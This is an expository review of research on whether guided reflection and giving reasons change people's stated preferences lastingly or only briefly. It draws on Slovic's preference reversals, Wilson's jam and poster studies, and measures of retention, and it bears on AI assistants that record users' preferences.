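# Does guided reflection settle personal preferences or only shift them?

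## What guided reflection is, and how to tell a settled preference from a moved one

An AI assistant that acts on someone's behalf needs a record of what that person wants. It can ask at once and store the answer, or it can first use guided reflection, which is any procedure that prompts a person to think about a preference before stating it. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied such procedures for decades, with mixed results. In some experiments, reflection changes people's answers for a short time and leads to choices they later regret. In others, the new view lasts, at least in part. Designers therefore cannot assume that an answer given after reflection is any truer than the one the person would have given immediately.

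*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system in which a person comments on examples of behaviour, such as a character picking apples in a small grid world with several orchards. The person explains why the behaviour is or is not respectful, then responds to a language model's guess at which features they are relying on and its suggestions of others to consider. A second language model uses the whole dialogue to judge new cases as that person would. In two studies with 30 participants in all, this was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. But the participants labelled the 50 test scenarios straight after the dialogue, with no second round on a later day. The gain is therefore good evidence that the system captured what people thought at the end of the session, but it does not show whether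 they had thought so the day before or would think so a week later.

### What people reflect on, and how

A preference ranks options, such as one job over another. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a single thing, such as a tax or a neighbourhood. Values are goals or principles, such as achievement or care for others, that a person brings to many situations. Value priorities are how important each value is to the person relative to the others.

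The distinction matters because reflection may change one of these without changing the others. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. ("Labile" means easily shifted.) Someone may care about rivers for forty years and still not know how many dollars a cleaner river is worth to them, so an experiment could change the dollar figure without changing how much they care.

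Researchers have guided reflection in four main ways. In reasons analysis, a person explains why they like or dislike something before rating or choosing it. In working through trade-offs, a person decides how much of one good thing to give up for another, or considers two of their own answers that conflict. The third way is discussion with other people. Its most elaborate form is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, talk in moderated small groups and question experts. In an AI dialogue, software acts as the interviewer and may use any of the other three methods.

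### Two views of what reflection does

On one view a preference is there before anyone asks, and reflection uncovers it. The economist Charles Plott set this out in 1996 in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, under the name of the discovered preference hypothesis. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, gives the argument in brief. Each person has coherent preferences, but decisions do not always reveal them. In an unfamiliar task various biases can sway behaviour. Given enough incentive and enough experience, the person arrives at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences. (A considered preference, in the plainer sense of the preference a person states after guided reflection, carries no such guarantee.)

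The rival view is that people often form a preference while answering the question. This is usually called a constructed preference. Slovic (1995) takes this view in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrating it with a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. The book that Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited under the same title describes people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

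Much of the case that preferences are constructed rests on preference reversals. In an experiment that Slovic recounts, players on the floor of a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose each about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the second. Players paid more attention to the chance of winning when choosing and to the size of the prize when pricing. The two procedures give different answers about which bet the players preferred, and nothing in the data shows that either answer is the real one.

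Economists challenged this result. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists. The reversals still occurred when they reran the experiment with controls for these problems.

The two views differ most clearly in what they imply about repeated asking. If Plott is right, practice should bring a person's answers to different wordings together, and the answers should then stay the same. If preferences are constructed, a person may well give the same answer to the same question on another day, because the same cues are present. But a new wording can change the answer, and an answer that depended on one session's cues can drift back once those cues are gone. Repeating an identical question is therefore a poor way to tell the two views apart. A better test is to start people with different wordings and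 check whether their answers converge.

Results of that sort are mixed. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A supporter of Plott can read this as people discovering their preferences, but it looks equally like training in consistency, since a person who loses money whenever two answers disagree has reason to align them whatever they prefer. Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of the standard theory of rational choice often persisted in their own tests, which gave people repeated, paid experience of the tasks and sometimes used markets.

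In emails to Sugden in 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described asking people two related questions in either order. One asks whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they already had, and the other whether they would buy one after losing the same sum in cash. People who began with the lost ticket often switched from not buying to buying when the cash question followed, while those who began with the cash said they would buy in both cases. Because both orders ended at buying, Kahneman concluded that people regard that answer as closer to their true self. He saw a different result with a problem about an epidemic, which is described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. People who saw that their answers to the two versions clashed were, in his word, "dumbfounded", and had no sense that either answer was truer. These were informal observations, and Sugden remains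 sceptical of the whole idea of a true self, but they suggest that the uncovering view may fit some questions and not others.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a plausible middle position that people construct preferences when a domain is new to them and develop more stable ones with experience. They tested this on 84 students using irritating noises, for which few people have established tastes. Some students first read descriptions of the noises, some heard them one at a time, some made easy choices in which one option was plainly better, and some made hard choices in which a louder noise might earn more points. Preferences settled fastest in the last group, which had faced real trade-offs. On this account, people can construct a preference at first and later retrieve it when asked again.

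*The Synthesis of Preference*, a marketing research paper, argues that much real-world preference is inherent or stable, and that controlled laboratory experiments risk overstating how much people construct their preferences. Construction is easy to find in experiments that use odd noises or gambles with chips, but it is probably harder to find in a person's wish to live near their children.

### Three meanings of "stable"

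"Stable" can mean that a person gives the same answer on a later day, or that they give the same answer when the question is worded differently. Slovic divides the second requirement into description invariance, meaning that the answer should not depend on how someone describes the options, and procedure invariance, meaning that it should not depend on the method of asking, such as choosing or pricing. "Stable" can also mean that the answer predicts what the person later does or how satisfied they are with their choice.

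A preference can pass one of these tests and fail another. Some of the gamblers kept choosing the safer bet while putting a higher price on the long shot. Their answers stayed the same when the question was repeated but reversed when they priced the bets instead of choosing between them. This exposed them to what economists call a money pump. The experimenter sells such a player the long shot at the player's own high price, swaps it for the safer bet that the player prefers, and buys that back at the player's lower price for it. The player has then lost money without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle.

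An answer can also pass the wording test for reasons other than a settled preference. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* presents evidence that context sways people less when they state a price than when they choose. The proposed reason is that being asked for a price makes people think of outside standards, such as the market price of similar goods. If so, some of the steadiness comes from those standards rather than from the person's own preference.

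Feeling certain about a preference is different from choosing consistently. Hoeffler and Ariely measured both how strongly people said they preferred an option and how consistent their actual choices were. Blair and colleagues designed their dialogue to move on once the user confirms that their view is stable. At that point, the user is reporting a feeling only minutes after the reflection that produced it.

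None of the three kinds of stability makes an answer a good one. A person may repeat an answer only because they remember giving it. A false claim that nobody corrects can shift a view for years. Fischhoff points out that people look for cues in a world that might be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Skilful advertising can also produce high retention. Satisfaction gives a partly independent check, and it can count against reflection. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 2006) found that explaining their tastes before choosing a poster left students less satisfied with their choice. Fading is ambiguous too, since a view may slip back because the reflection was shallow or because the person has forgotten a true and relevant fact.

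If reflection uncovers an existing preference, the better answer is the one closer to that preference. If reflection builds the preference, there may be nothing to compare the answer with, so we have to judge how it was built. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, therefore want people who design value surveys to work as architects of a defensible answer rather than archaeologists digging for one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, take up the architect comparison and propose a "building code". They say the code must take purpose into account, since predicting what people will do and designing something for them are different tasks. A shopping assistant used to predict tomorrow's order, for example, may do better with the unreflective answer.

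### Measuring how far an answer moves

To say how much reflection did, one needs at least three measurements and a comparison group that answers the same questions on the same days without reflecting. Let R0, R1 and R2 be the reflecting group's average answers before reflection, right after it and at a later date, and let C0, C1 and C2 be the comparison group's. Then:

immediate shift = (R1 − R0) − (C1 − C0)

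remaining shift = (R2 − R0) − (C2 − C0)

retention = remaining shift ÷ immediate shift

A study without a comparison group can provide only raw retention, (R2 − R0) ÷ (R1 − R0). This measure doesn't separate the effects of reflection from changes that news, practice or the passing of time would have caused anyway.

Take an invented case in which 100 people reflect on whether to support some proposal and 100 others do not.

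| Support for the proposal | Before | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting group | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Comparison group | 40% | 42% | 42% |

The reflecting group rose by 20 points and the comparison group by 2, so the immediate shift is 18 points. Later, the reflecting group is 10 points above its starting score and the comparison group is still 2 points above its own, so 8 points remain. Retention is 8 ÷ 18, or 44 per cent. Raw retention, which ignores the comparison group, would be 10 ÷ 20, or 50 per cent.

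These percentages are imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the later difference between 50 and 42 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the remaining 8 points could easily be due to chance. Retention is also unreliable when the immediate shift is small, because it is a ratio. A shift of 2 points that shrinks to 1 gives a retention of 50 per cent, which is uninformative.

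A deeper problem for anyone who wants to store the views of individuals is that group averages don't show who changed their mind. Support could fall from 60 to 50 people out of 100 because 10 people left, or because 25 left and 15 others joined, in which case 40 people changed their answers. Retention for the group would still be 44 per cent even if all 20 people whom reflection had won over went back, 5 of the original supporters left, and 15 people who had never supported the proposal now did.

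Response instability catches what the average misses. It is how often a person answers the same question differently when asked again:

response instability = people whose second answer differs from their first ÷ people who answered both times

Between the second and third measurements, the share of people who change their answers is 10 per cent in the first version of the example and 40 per cent in the other two. On a rating scale, the average size of each person's change is more informative than a count of those who changed, because tiny changes are common. The comparison group is essential here too, because some people will answer differently the second time even if nobody has prompted them to think.

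### Four possible outcomes

With these measures, the effects of guided reflection fall into four patterns.

| Outcome | Immediate shift | Retention | Response instability, against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift that lasts | Clear | High | Any |
| A shift that fades | Clear | Near zero | Any |
| Less variation without a shift | Near zero | Not meaningful | Lower |
| More variation | Any | Any | Higher |

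The patterns can overlap. The invented example falls between a shift that lasts and one that fades, and either kind of shift can come with more variation or less.

*The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) reports a case in which a shift in preferences faded. In the study, 28 students rated features of a job, such as the commute, the office and the salary, on a scale from −5 to +5. They then chose between two closely matched job offers, under instructions to weigh all the pros and cons carefully, and rated the features again right after choosing and a week later. A score for how far the ratings favoured the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it, then fell to 0.10 a week later, which was not significantly different from the first score. Weighing the offers had not changed which job the students favoured, but had temporarily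 strengthened a mild existing preference enough to make the decision comfortable.

A second experiment with 82 students measured the same thing within about 15 minutes, and its results were less clear-cut than the paper's title. For one pair of jobs, the score rose from 0.84 to 1.56 and then fell to 1.01, a raw retention of 24 per cent. For the other pair, it rose from 0.24 to 0.97 and then fell only to 0.90, a raw retention of 90 per cent, mainly because the students who had taken the better-paid job kept their inflated ratings. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this group, but they note that in the first experiment the shift for the same pair of jobs had disappeared after a week.

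The importance ratings, on a scale from 0 to 8, are the most relevant results for a system that stores priorities. In the first experiment, students initially gave the features that favoured their eventual choice and the features that counted against it the same average weight, 5.7. Just after the choice, the averages were 5.9 for the favourable features and 4.57 for the unfavourable ones. A week later, they were 5.16 and 4.75. Most of the gap had closed, but mainly because the favourable features had lost weight; the weight on the unfavourable ones had hardly recovered. Since both weights ended below 5.7, part of the decline may have nothing to do with the choice. The experiment had no group that rated the features three times without choosing, so we can't tell how much.

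The jobs were imaginary, and before the final ratings the students learned that both offers were no longer available. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to the person, or when the person keeps returning to the decision. The second condition might well apply to a preference that an assistant stores and acts on every week.

A study that reports only averages will miss a drop in variation that comes without a shift. Suppose people who used to waver between yes and no now give the same answer each time, and half settle on yes and half on no. The average hasn't changed, but a record of any one person's view has become much more reliable. More variation makes the record less reliable. Someone who gives reasons for liking a flat may think of the rent on Monday and the light on Thursday, and rate it differently each time, so the rating a system stores depends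 on which day it asked.

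## Asking people to give reasons for what they like

An AI assistant trying to learn someone's taste would probably ask why they like a particular flat, as a friend or estate agent would. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues ran a series of experiments on how giving reasons affects what people like. They concluded that analysing their reasons for liking something can change what people prefer, that the new preference tends to wear off, and that anyone who makes a choice before then may come to regret it. The evidence for the initial change is fairly good, but the evidence that preferences later change back is weaker than its reputation, and the most direct part of it comes from one small experiment with posters.

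### How well people know why they like something

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly make somebody choose that way and giving that as their own reason. The reason can be correct, but only if their guess happens to match the actual cause.

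*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper about explanations that are false but sincere, recounts an earlier consumer survey in which people chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by citing things like quality and did not mention the pair's position.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), the psychologists Newell and Shanks question this interpretation, pointing out that position may have mattered only because people looked at the stockings from left to right. A shopper who prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before will choose the rightmost of four identical pairs, and she is telling the truth when she says she was judging quality. They argue that saying position unconsciously drove her choice is like saying that someone who took the flat she saw on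 Thursday, after seeing others earlier in the week, was unconsciously influenced by the day. They also cite later studies in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than outside observers did.

According to *Introspection illusion*, an online encyclopedia article, Wilson accepted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far, but he kept a more moderate version. In *Self-Knowledge*, a later review, Wilson and Dunn still count some of the processes behind attitudes among the parts of the mind that people cannot observe.

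On the moderate view, people know some but not all of what drives their judgements. To measure the gap, researchers collect many judgements from one person, estimate statistically how much weight each piece of information carried, and compare those weights with the ones the person states. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

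People seem to find it easier to recognise their own weights than to state them. In another study that Newell and Shanks describe, general practitioners made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts of weights, one of them estimated from that doctor's own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Newell and Shanks think that part of the remaining gap comes from clumsy measurement, such as asking for importance ratings only once, after a long run of judgements. Even so, the doctors missed their own charts about half the time, so their insight was only partial.

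### How a reason can change a preference

The mechanism that Wilson and colleagues propose requires only this moderate claim. In their example, someone likes a Monet painting at first, although she can't say exactly why. When she looks for reasons, the easiest ones to put into words are that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a boring subject. Neither had much to do with her first reaction, but she adopts the less favourable view they imply, and for a while she likes the painting less. Later she forgets the reasons, goes back to looking at paintings in her usual way, and likes the painting again.

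Wilson and colleagues describe this as a change in how much weight a person gives to different features. Such a change can reverse a choice. Suppose a student's liking for a poster depends on its mood, which she finds hard to describe, and its humour, which she finds easy to describe. She scores each out of 10. Mood normally carries 80 per cent of the weight, but only 40 per cent after she has given reasons.

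| Poster | Mood | Humour | Liking, usual weights | Liking after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet print | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Cat with a caption | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

She sees the same mood and humour in each poster as before. She gives humour more weight only because she can talk about it, and that is enough to put the cat poster ahead. If she takes it home and her usual weights return, she will have a poster she rates at 4.0 instead of one she rates at 6.6.

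Wilson and colleagues say that the reasons that come to mind most easily sometimes don't match a person's feelings, especially when the person knows little about the subject. They accept that people are good at justifying what they already want, and quote Benjamin Franklin to that effect. They also cite earlier studies in which people concentrated on their feelings without trying to explain them. That kind of reflection did not disrupt attitudes in the same way, which suggests that the disruption comes from searching for reasons rather than from simply paying attention to a preference.

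Newell and Shanks agree that giving reasons can make a choice worse, but they don't think hidden influences are needed to explain this. They suggest that the person brings in extra considerations and gives them the wrong weight. The person may have had conscious reasons for the first choice and then thought of something new. This explains the immediate shift as well as Wilson's account does. But it doesn't imply that the old weights will return, so it is important to measure the preference again later. If the new preference lasts, it might be the result of useful rethinking.

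### Jams and psychology courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, reported two experiments that compared people's preferences with expert opinion. In the first, 49 students tasted five brands of strawberry jam, chosen to cover a range of quality as judged by trained experts. One group then wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the comparison group wrote why they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams.

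The students' ranking of the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55 in the comparison group and 0.11 among the students who had given reasons. Wilson and colleagues report that the ratings were as spread out among the students who gave reasons as in the comparison group, so these students had come to prefer different jams rather than becoming indifferent.

Newell and Shanks note that the students' ratings in this experiment matched the reasons they had given very closely (*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, The MIT Press Reader, an extract from their book *Open Minded*). The students therefore knew the immediate reasons for their ratings, even if these differed from the experts'. They may also have made their ratings fit their reasons because they expected the experimenters to check for consistency.

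Another problem is that most of the students tasted all five jams before they wrote anything, so they had to explain their tastes from memory. That may have pushed them towards features that are easy to recall and describe, such as chunkiness. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but that is too small a group to draw conclusions from.

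These two points suggest that the shift came partly from a wish to look consistent, or from a poor memory of the jams, and less from the act of explaining. Neither shows that the preferences stayed the same. They only slightly reduce the concern about systems that interview people about their tastes, because people in an interview often talk about things that are not in front of them, and they too may want their answers to be consistent.

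The use of expert ratings as the standard is a more basic weakness, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. If the experts prefer one brand and a student prefers another, it's hard to see what harm has been done. Agreement with experts would be a sensible test of whether students can detect quality, but a person can't be wrong about which jam they enjoy. The experiment also ended with the ratings, so it didn't test retention.

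The second experiment used choices with more at stake. Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about college courses and compared their choices with expert opinion, meaning evaluations by students who had already taken the courses. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, describes nine psychology courses and three groups of students. The control group only read the information. The second group also wrote down why they would or wouldn't want to take each course. The third group stopped at each piece of information and rated whether it made them more or less likely to take the course.

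Wilson and Schooler found that both exercises led to choices that matched expert opinion less well. They think that giving reasons directed students towards the wrong criteria, and that rating every attribute made the courses look more alike. For example, if a course has an outstanding teacher and three trivial drawbacks, a student who scores all four may treat them as comparable and rate the course as average.

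According to AcaWiki, the students who rated everything did worse than those who gave reasons. The reason-givers' ratings of the courses did not differ significantly from the control group's, but giving reasons did affect which courses they signed up for. If that summary is right, it doesn't fit neatly with Wilson's mechanism, in which attitudes change first and behaviour later drifts back to normal. It also suggests that asking people to rate every feature of every option could be a worse guide to what they want than asking them for reasons.

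Former students are a better standard than jam experts because they had taken the courses. But a course they liked could still be a waste of time for someone else.

### Posters to take home

In the poster experiment, published in 1993, Wilson and colleagues judged preferences by people's own satisfaction weeks later rather than by expert opinion. Forty-three female undergraduates, tested one at a time, looked at five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which students in an earlier test had liked, and three were humorous posters that had been much less popular. Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their major, choice of university and career plans. All the students then rated the posters from 1 to 9.

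The experimenter then told the student that the study was over and that she could take home a copy of her favorite poster. The experimenter left the room while the student chose from bins of rolled-up posters with only the blank side showing. The researchers later worked out which poster each student had taken by counting the ones left.

| Poster | Average rating, no reasons | Average rating, reasons | Chose it, no reasons | Chose it, reasons |
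|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Giving reasons lowered students' ratings of both art posters and raised their ratings of all three humorous ones. Among students who gave reasons, 14 of 22 took an art poster, compared with 20 of 21 in the comparison group.

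The written reasons fit the proposed mechanism. Students gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the art posters, the averages were much closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. Anyone reading only these reasons would conclude that the students preferred the humorous posters, although the comparison group overwhelmingly preferred the art posters. The attitude implied by a student's reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with her ratings of the posters and 0.58 with her choice.

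Some of Newell and Shanks's doubts about the jam study apply less to the poster study. The posters were in the room while the students wrote, so the students didn't have to rely on a fading memory. The experimenter told them that they would not have to hand in their reasons, and later threw the sheets in a waste bin in front of them. The students rated the posters alone and put their answers in a closed box. A student might still have wanted to seem consistent to herself, but she had little reason to try to impress the experimenter, and the effect extended to a poster that she was going to keep.

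At the end of the semester, a different experimenter, who didn't know which group each student had been in, reached 40 of the 43 by telephone. The average wait was 25 days, excluding eight students from an earlier semester who had waited about six months. Leaving those eight out barely changed the results. The caller asked whether the student still had the poster, whether she had hung it up, whether she planned to keep it over the summer, how much she liked it and how much money she would want for it. Wilson and colleagues converted the answers to standard scores, which show how far each answer was above or below the overall average. The comparison group averaged +0.26 and the students who had given reasons averaged −0.26. If giving reasons had no effect, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in 50.

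Before choosing, the students who gave reasons rated the poster they were about to pick slightly higher, on average, than the comparison group did, so their disappointment developed later. People also tend to talk themselves into liking what they have chosen, and Wilson and colleagues argue that without this tendency the drop in satisfaction might have been larger.

This deals with the complaint about experts, because each student is judging her own poster. But a poster suits the test unusually well. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* points out that a poster has no practical value beyond pleasing its owner, so an immediate feeling is probably a good basis for choosing one, though perhaps not for choosing a pension.

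### Whether the old preference came back

Wilson and colleagues believe that the students' original tastes returned once the posters were on their walls. To measure that, they would have had to ask the students to rate all five posters again. If the original tastes had returned, the reason-givers would have rated the Monet higher and the cats lower than before. The caller asked only about the poster each student owned, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the shift in preference lasted. The experiment shows that giving reasons reduced later satisfaction, and a reasonable guess is that this happened because the shift faded.

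If the guess is right, the disappointment should be concentrated among the reason-givers who took a humorous poster, because those who took an art poster got the kind their usual taste would have led them to choose. The reason-givers with a humorous poster were the least satisfied, averaging −0.45 across the five questions. But those with an art poster were also less satisfied than students in the comparison group with an art poster, averaging −0.10 compared with +0.23. At the follow-up, 14 reason-givers had an art poster and only six had a humorous one, so the art-poster owners account for more than half of the difference between the reason-givers and the comparison group.

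Wilson and colleagues tested whether giving reasons lowered satisfaction more for one type of poster than for the other, and the result was not close to significant. They warn against reading much into this, because the students chose their own posters and only one person in the comparison group took a humorous one. With so few people, the test would probably have missed a real difference. The prediction most specific to the theory therefore remains unconfirmed.

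The disappointment could have other explanations. A student who has written down the faults of a Monet may keep noticing them every morning, in which case the effect of giving reasons would have lasted rather than faded. Or a humorous poster may become less funny to anyone who sees it daily, whatever made them choose it. The comparison group had only one humorous poster, too few to test this.

Wilson's group had further reason to think that the new attitudes fade. In earlier experiments, which Wilson, Dunn and colleagues published in 1984 and reviewed in 1989, the attitudes people stated after analysing their reasons predicted their later behaviour less well. The mismatch was most likely when some time had passed between the statement and the behaviour. Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people answer the questionnaire with their new reasons in mind, then act on their usual way of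 judging things.

But a poor prediction doesn't prove that the old attitude has returned. If giving reasons made people's answers more erratic, those answers would also predict behaviour less well, even if no one had returned to an earlier view. The poster results count somewhat against this explanation. When students chose a poster minutes after rating them, their ratings matched their choices about equally well in both groups, with an average correlation of 0.60. So the new attitudes were coherent enough to act on at the time, and the mismatch seems to arise in later behaviour.

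The job ratings that Simon and colleagues collected come closer to measuring fading directly, but the students who gave them did not have to explain their tastes. A convincing test would need repeated ratings of all five posters from students who give reasons and students who don't. Wilson and colleagues themselves called for more direct evidence.

### What happened when others looked

A short search found no direct replications of the jam, course and poster experiments, but it may have missed some. The closest match is another poster experiment, by Ap Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden. According to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014), one group saw the posters one by one on a screen and was encouraged to look carefully and list on paper what they liked and disliked. A brief item on ArtsJournal, apparently about the same experiment, reports that people who contemplated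 five posters thoroughly were less satisfied with their choice than people who only glanced at them. That agrees with Wilson's result, but a blog post and a news digest are weak sources for the finding, and the procedure did not separate the effect of listing reasons from that of looking longer.

Dijksterhuis also claimed more broadly that people make better complicated choices after being distracted than after deliberating. In one early experiment, 60 per cent of participants picked the best of four imaginary cars after a distraction, compared with 25 per cent, no better than chance, after thinking it over. Many researchers, including Newell and Shanks, could not reproduce this. They cite a review of 17 data sets in which the smallest studies had produced the largest effects, a pattern that is typical when positive results that arose by chance are published and null results are not. The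 MIT Press Reader extract describes a later experiment with almost 400 people, in which about 60 per cent chose the best option regardless of how they decided.

Explaining one's tastes is different from thinking about cars for a few minutes, so these failures don't refute the experiments that asked people for reasons. They do justify some caution about the size of the effect, because a study of 43 students is small, and small studies that find a clear effect often overstate it.

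The car experiments have also made researchers consider what counts as a good choice. The experimenters usually decided which car was best, and in one case gave cup holders the same weight as fuel economy. Newell and his colleagues asked people, after they had chosen, how important each feature was to them. Most had chosen the car that their own weights favoured, whether they had deliberated, solved anagrams or answered at once. But people adjust their weights to fit a choice they have just made, as Simon and colleagues found with jobs, so the choice itself may have produced some of that agreement.

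Usher and colleagues (2011) avoided the problem by collecting the weights first. Newell and Shanks report that almost 70 per cent of the distracted participants then chose the option that was best by their own weights, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of those who had thought carefully. This is probably the strongest evidence from the car experiments that deliberation can make people's choices less consistent with what they had said mattered to them. The experiment had no group that chose immediately, so it can't show whether deliberation made choices worse or distraction made them better.

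Part of the harm may come from making people think for longer than they want to. In many of these studies, participants had to deliberate for a set time. In a 2008 study by Payne and colleagues, people who could take as long as they liked chose as well as the distracted group, and better than people who had to keep thinking. Whether more sessions make a difference is less clear. In a study by Wilson and Kraft, attitudes changed about as much in people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions as in people who did so once.

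## Which preferences are disturbed by giving reasons

Giving reasons disturbs some preferences much more than others. Someone who has supported the same football club since childhood can explain why at length and still support it afterward. Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to change an attitude mainly when the person knows little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, or when a reason against their current attitude happens to be on their mind.

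Which reasons come to mind is partly luck. A tenant who explains what she thinks of her flat on the day the boiler breaks will probably include the boiler among her reasons. An interviewer can also bring reasons to mind. The language model in Blair and colleagues' system suggests features for the user to consider, and those features are then easy to think of for the next few minutes.

### How much the person already knows

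In 1989, Wilson, Kraft and Dunn compared people who knew a lot about politics with people who knew little. According to a summary by Wilson and colleagues, the people who knew little changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, and the people who knew a lot did not. Those who knew little were more likely to think of a mixture of favourable and unfavourable reasons, which could imply a different attitude from the one they started with. Those who knew a lot thought of reasons that agreed with one another and tended to match their existing view.

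Suppose two voters both like a candidate for mayor. The first has followed the council for years and can name four of the candidate's decisions she approves of. The second likes the candidate's manner, and the only decision he can remember is a rise in parking charges. If both write down their reasons, the first voter's reasons confirm her view. The second voter's reasons are a complaint about parking and a vague remark about manner, so he may rate the candidate lower for a while, although parking had nothing to do with his original opinion.

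However, the 1989 study did not assign people to be more or less knowledgeable. People who know a lot about politics also tend to care more about it and have often defended their views in arguments, so that practice, rather than their knowledge, could explain why giving reasons disturbs their views less.

In three experiments reported in *Understanding Knowledge Effects on Attitude-Behavior Consistency*, Fabrigar, Petty and colleagues (2006) found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were based on knowledge relevant to that behaviour, especially when people had time to deliberate. The amount of knowledge made no difference. Someone can know a restaurant's history, owners and architect and still have little idea whether she would enjoy eating there. The experiments didn't test the effect of giving reasons, but the distinction between relevance and amount probably applies there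 too. Before asking a user why they like a neighbourhood, a system would learn more by asking whether they have lived somewhere similar than how much they have read about it.

The number of reasons people are asked for may also matter. A man who has to list ten reasons for liking a car, and gets stuck after four, might conclude that he doesn't like it much. Kellogg Insight's *How Many Reasons Do You Need to Like BMWs?* describes marketing researchers who expected this effect to depend on how well people know the brand. They hypothesized that people who hardly know it expect the list to be difficult, so they read nothing into the difficulty and judge the car by the few reasons they find.

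### When feelings and beliefs disagree

Giving reasons changes a person's stated preference mainly when their feelings and beliefs disagree, as when they enjoy something they believe is bad for them or admire a novel they don't enjoy. Reasons mostly express beliefs, so the preference a person states after giving them is closer to those beliefs.

The psychologists Murray Millar and Abraham Tesser tested this with puzzles in the 1980s. Before rating the puzzles, some people thought about how each one made them feel, and others thought about why they felt that way. Everyone could then work on the puzzles. Ratings made after thinking about feelings better predicted what people did when they were playing for fun, while ratings made after thinking about reasons were better predictors when people expected a test of the skill the puzzles exercised. In a second study, published in 1989, Millar and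 Tesser found this pattern mainly among people whose feelings and beliefs disagreed.

The risk therefore depends on how the recorded preference will be used. If an assistant asks a user to explain their preferences for both a pension and a playlist, and stores both answers in the same way, it will probably serve the user better on the pension.

Inconsistent information can strengthen an attitude as well as weaken it. In three experiments, Sengupta and Johar (2002) found that attitudes were stronger when people had a purpose that encouraged them to reconcile the inconsistency and conditions that helped them do it. Attitudes were weaker when the conditions were unfavourable. A user who writes down two conflicting reasons and must give a rating on the next screen probably faces unfavourable conditions.

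Even when feelings and beliefs agree, extra thought can make an answer more extreme. In experiments from the 1970s, people who had time to think about a likeable or dislikeable partner ended up with more extreme feelings about him than people the experimenters distracted. A system that asked people after they had thought this way would record the right preference but overstate its strength, which would matter when it had to weigh that preference against another.

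### The gap between the reasons and the choice

If an attitude shifts when people give reasons and later drifts back, as Wilson's group believes, it matters how soon they act on it.

A woman who explains her taste in sandwiches and then eats one will finish it while her reasons still seem good to her. If she explains her taste in sofas and then buys one, she may have ten years to change her mind. A stored preference is more like the sofa, because a system may act on it many months after the user explained it.

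The evidence on brands is less clear. Sengupta and Fitzsimons (2000) published a paper on whether analysing reasons for brand preferences leads to "disruption or reinforcement". Wilson's account predicts disruption, since the new attitude should fade. Research on careful thinking, discussed below, predicts the reverse, since people who have thought hard about a brand should keep their view of it. Sengupta and Fitzsimons presented their 2004 paper, *The Effect of Analyzing Reasons on the Stability of Brand Attitudes*, as a reconciliation of opposing predictions. It would therefore be rash to assume that a longer gap always makes a reasoned brand preference less reliable.

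The delay between experiencing something and giving reasons for liking or disliking it may also matter. There was a hint of this in the jam experiment. An interviewer can easily allow for this by asking about a flat while the user is looking at it.

### Values that people rarely have to defend

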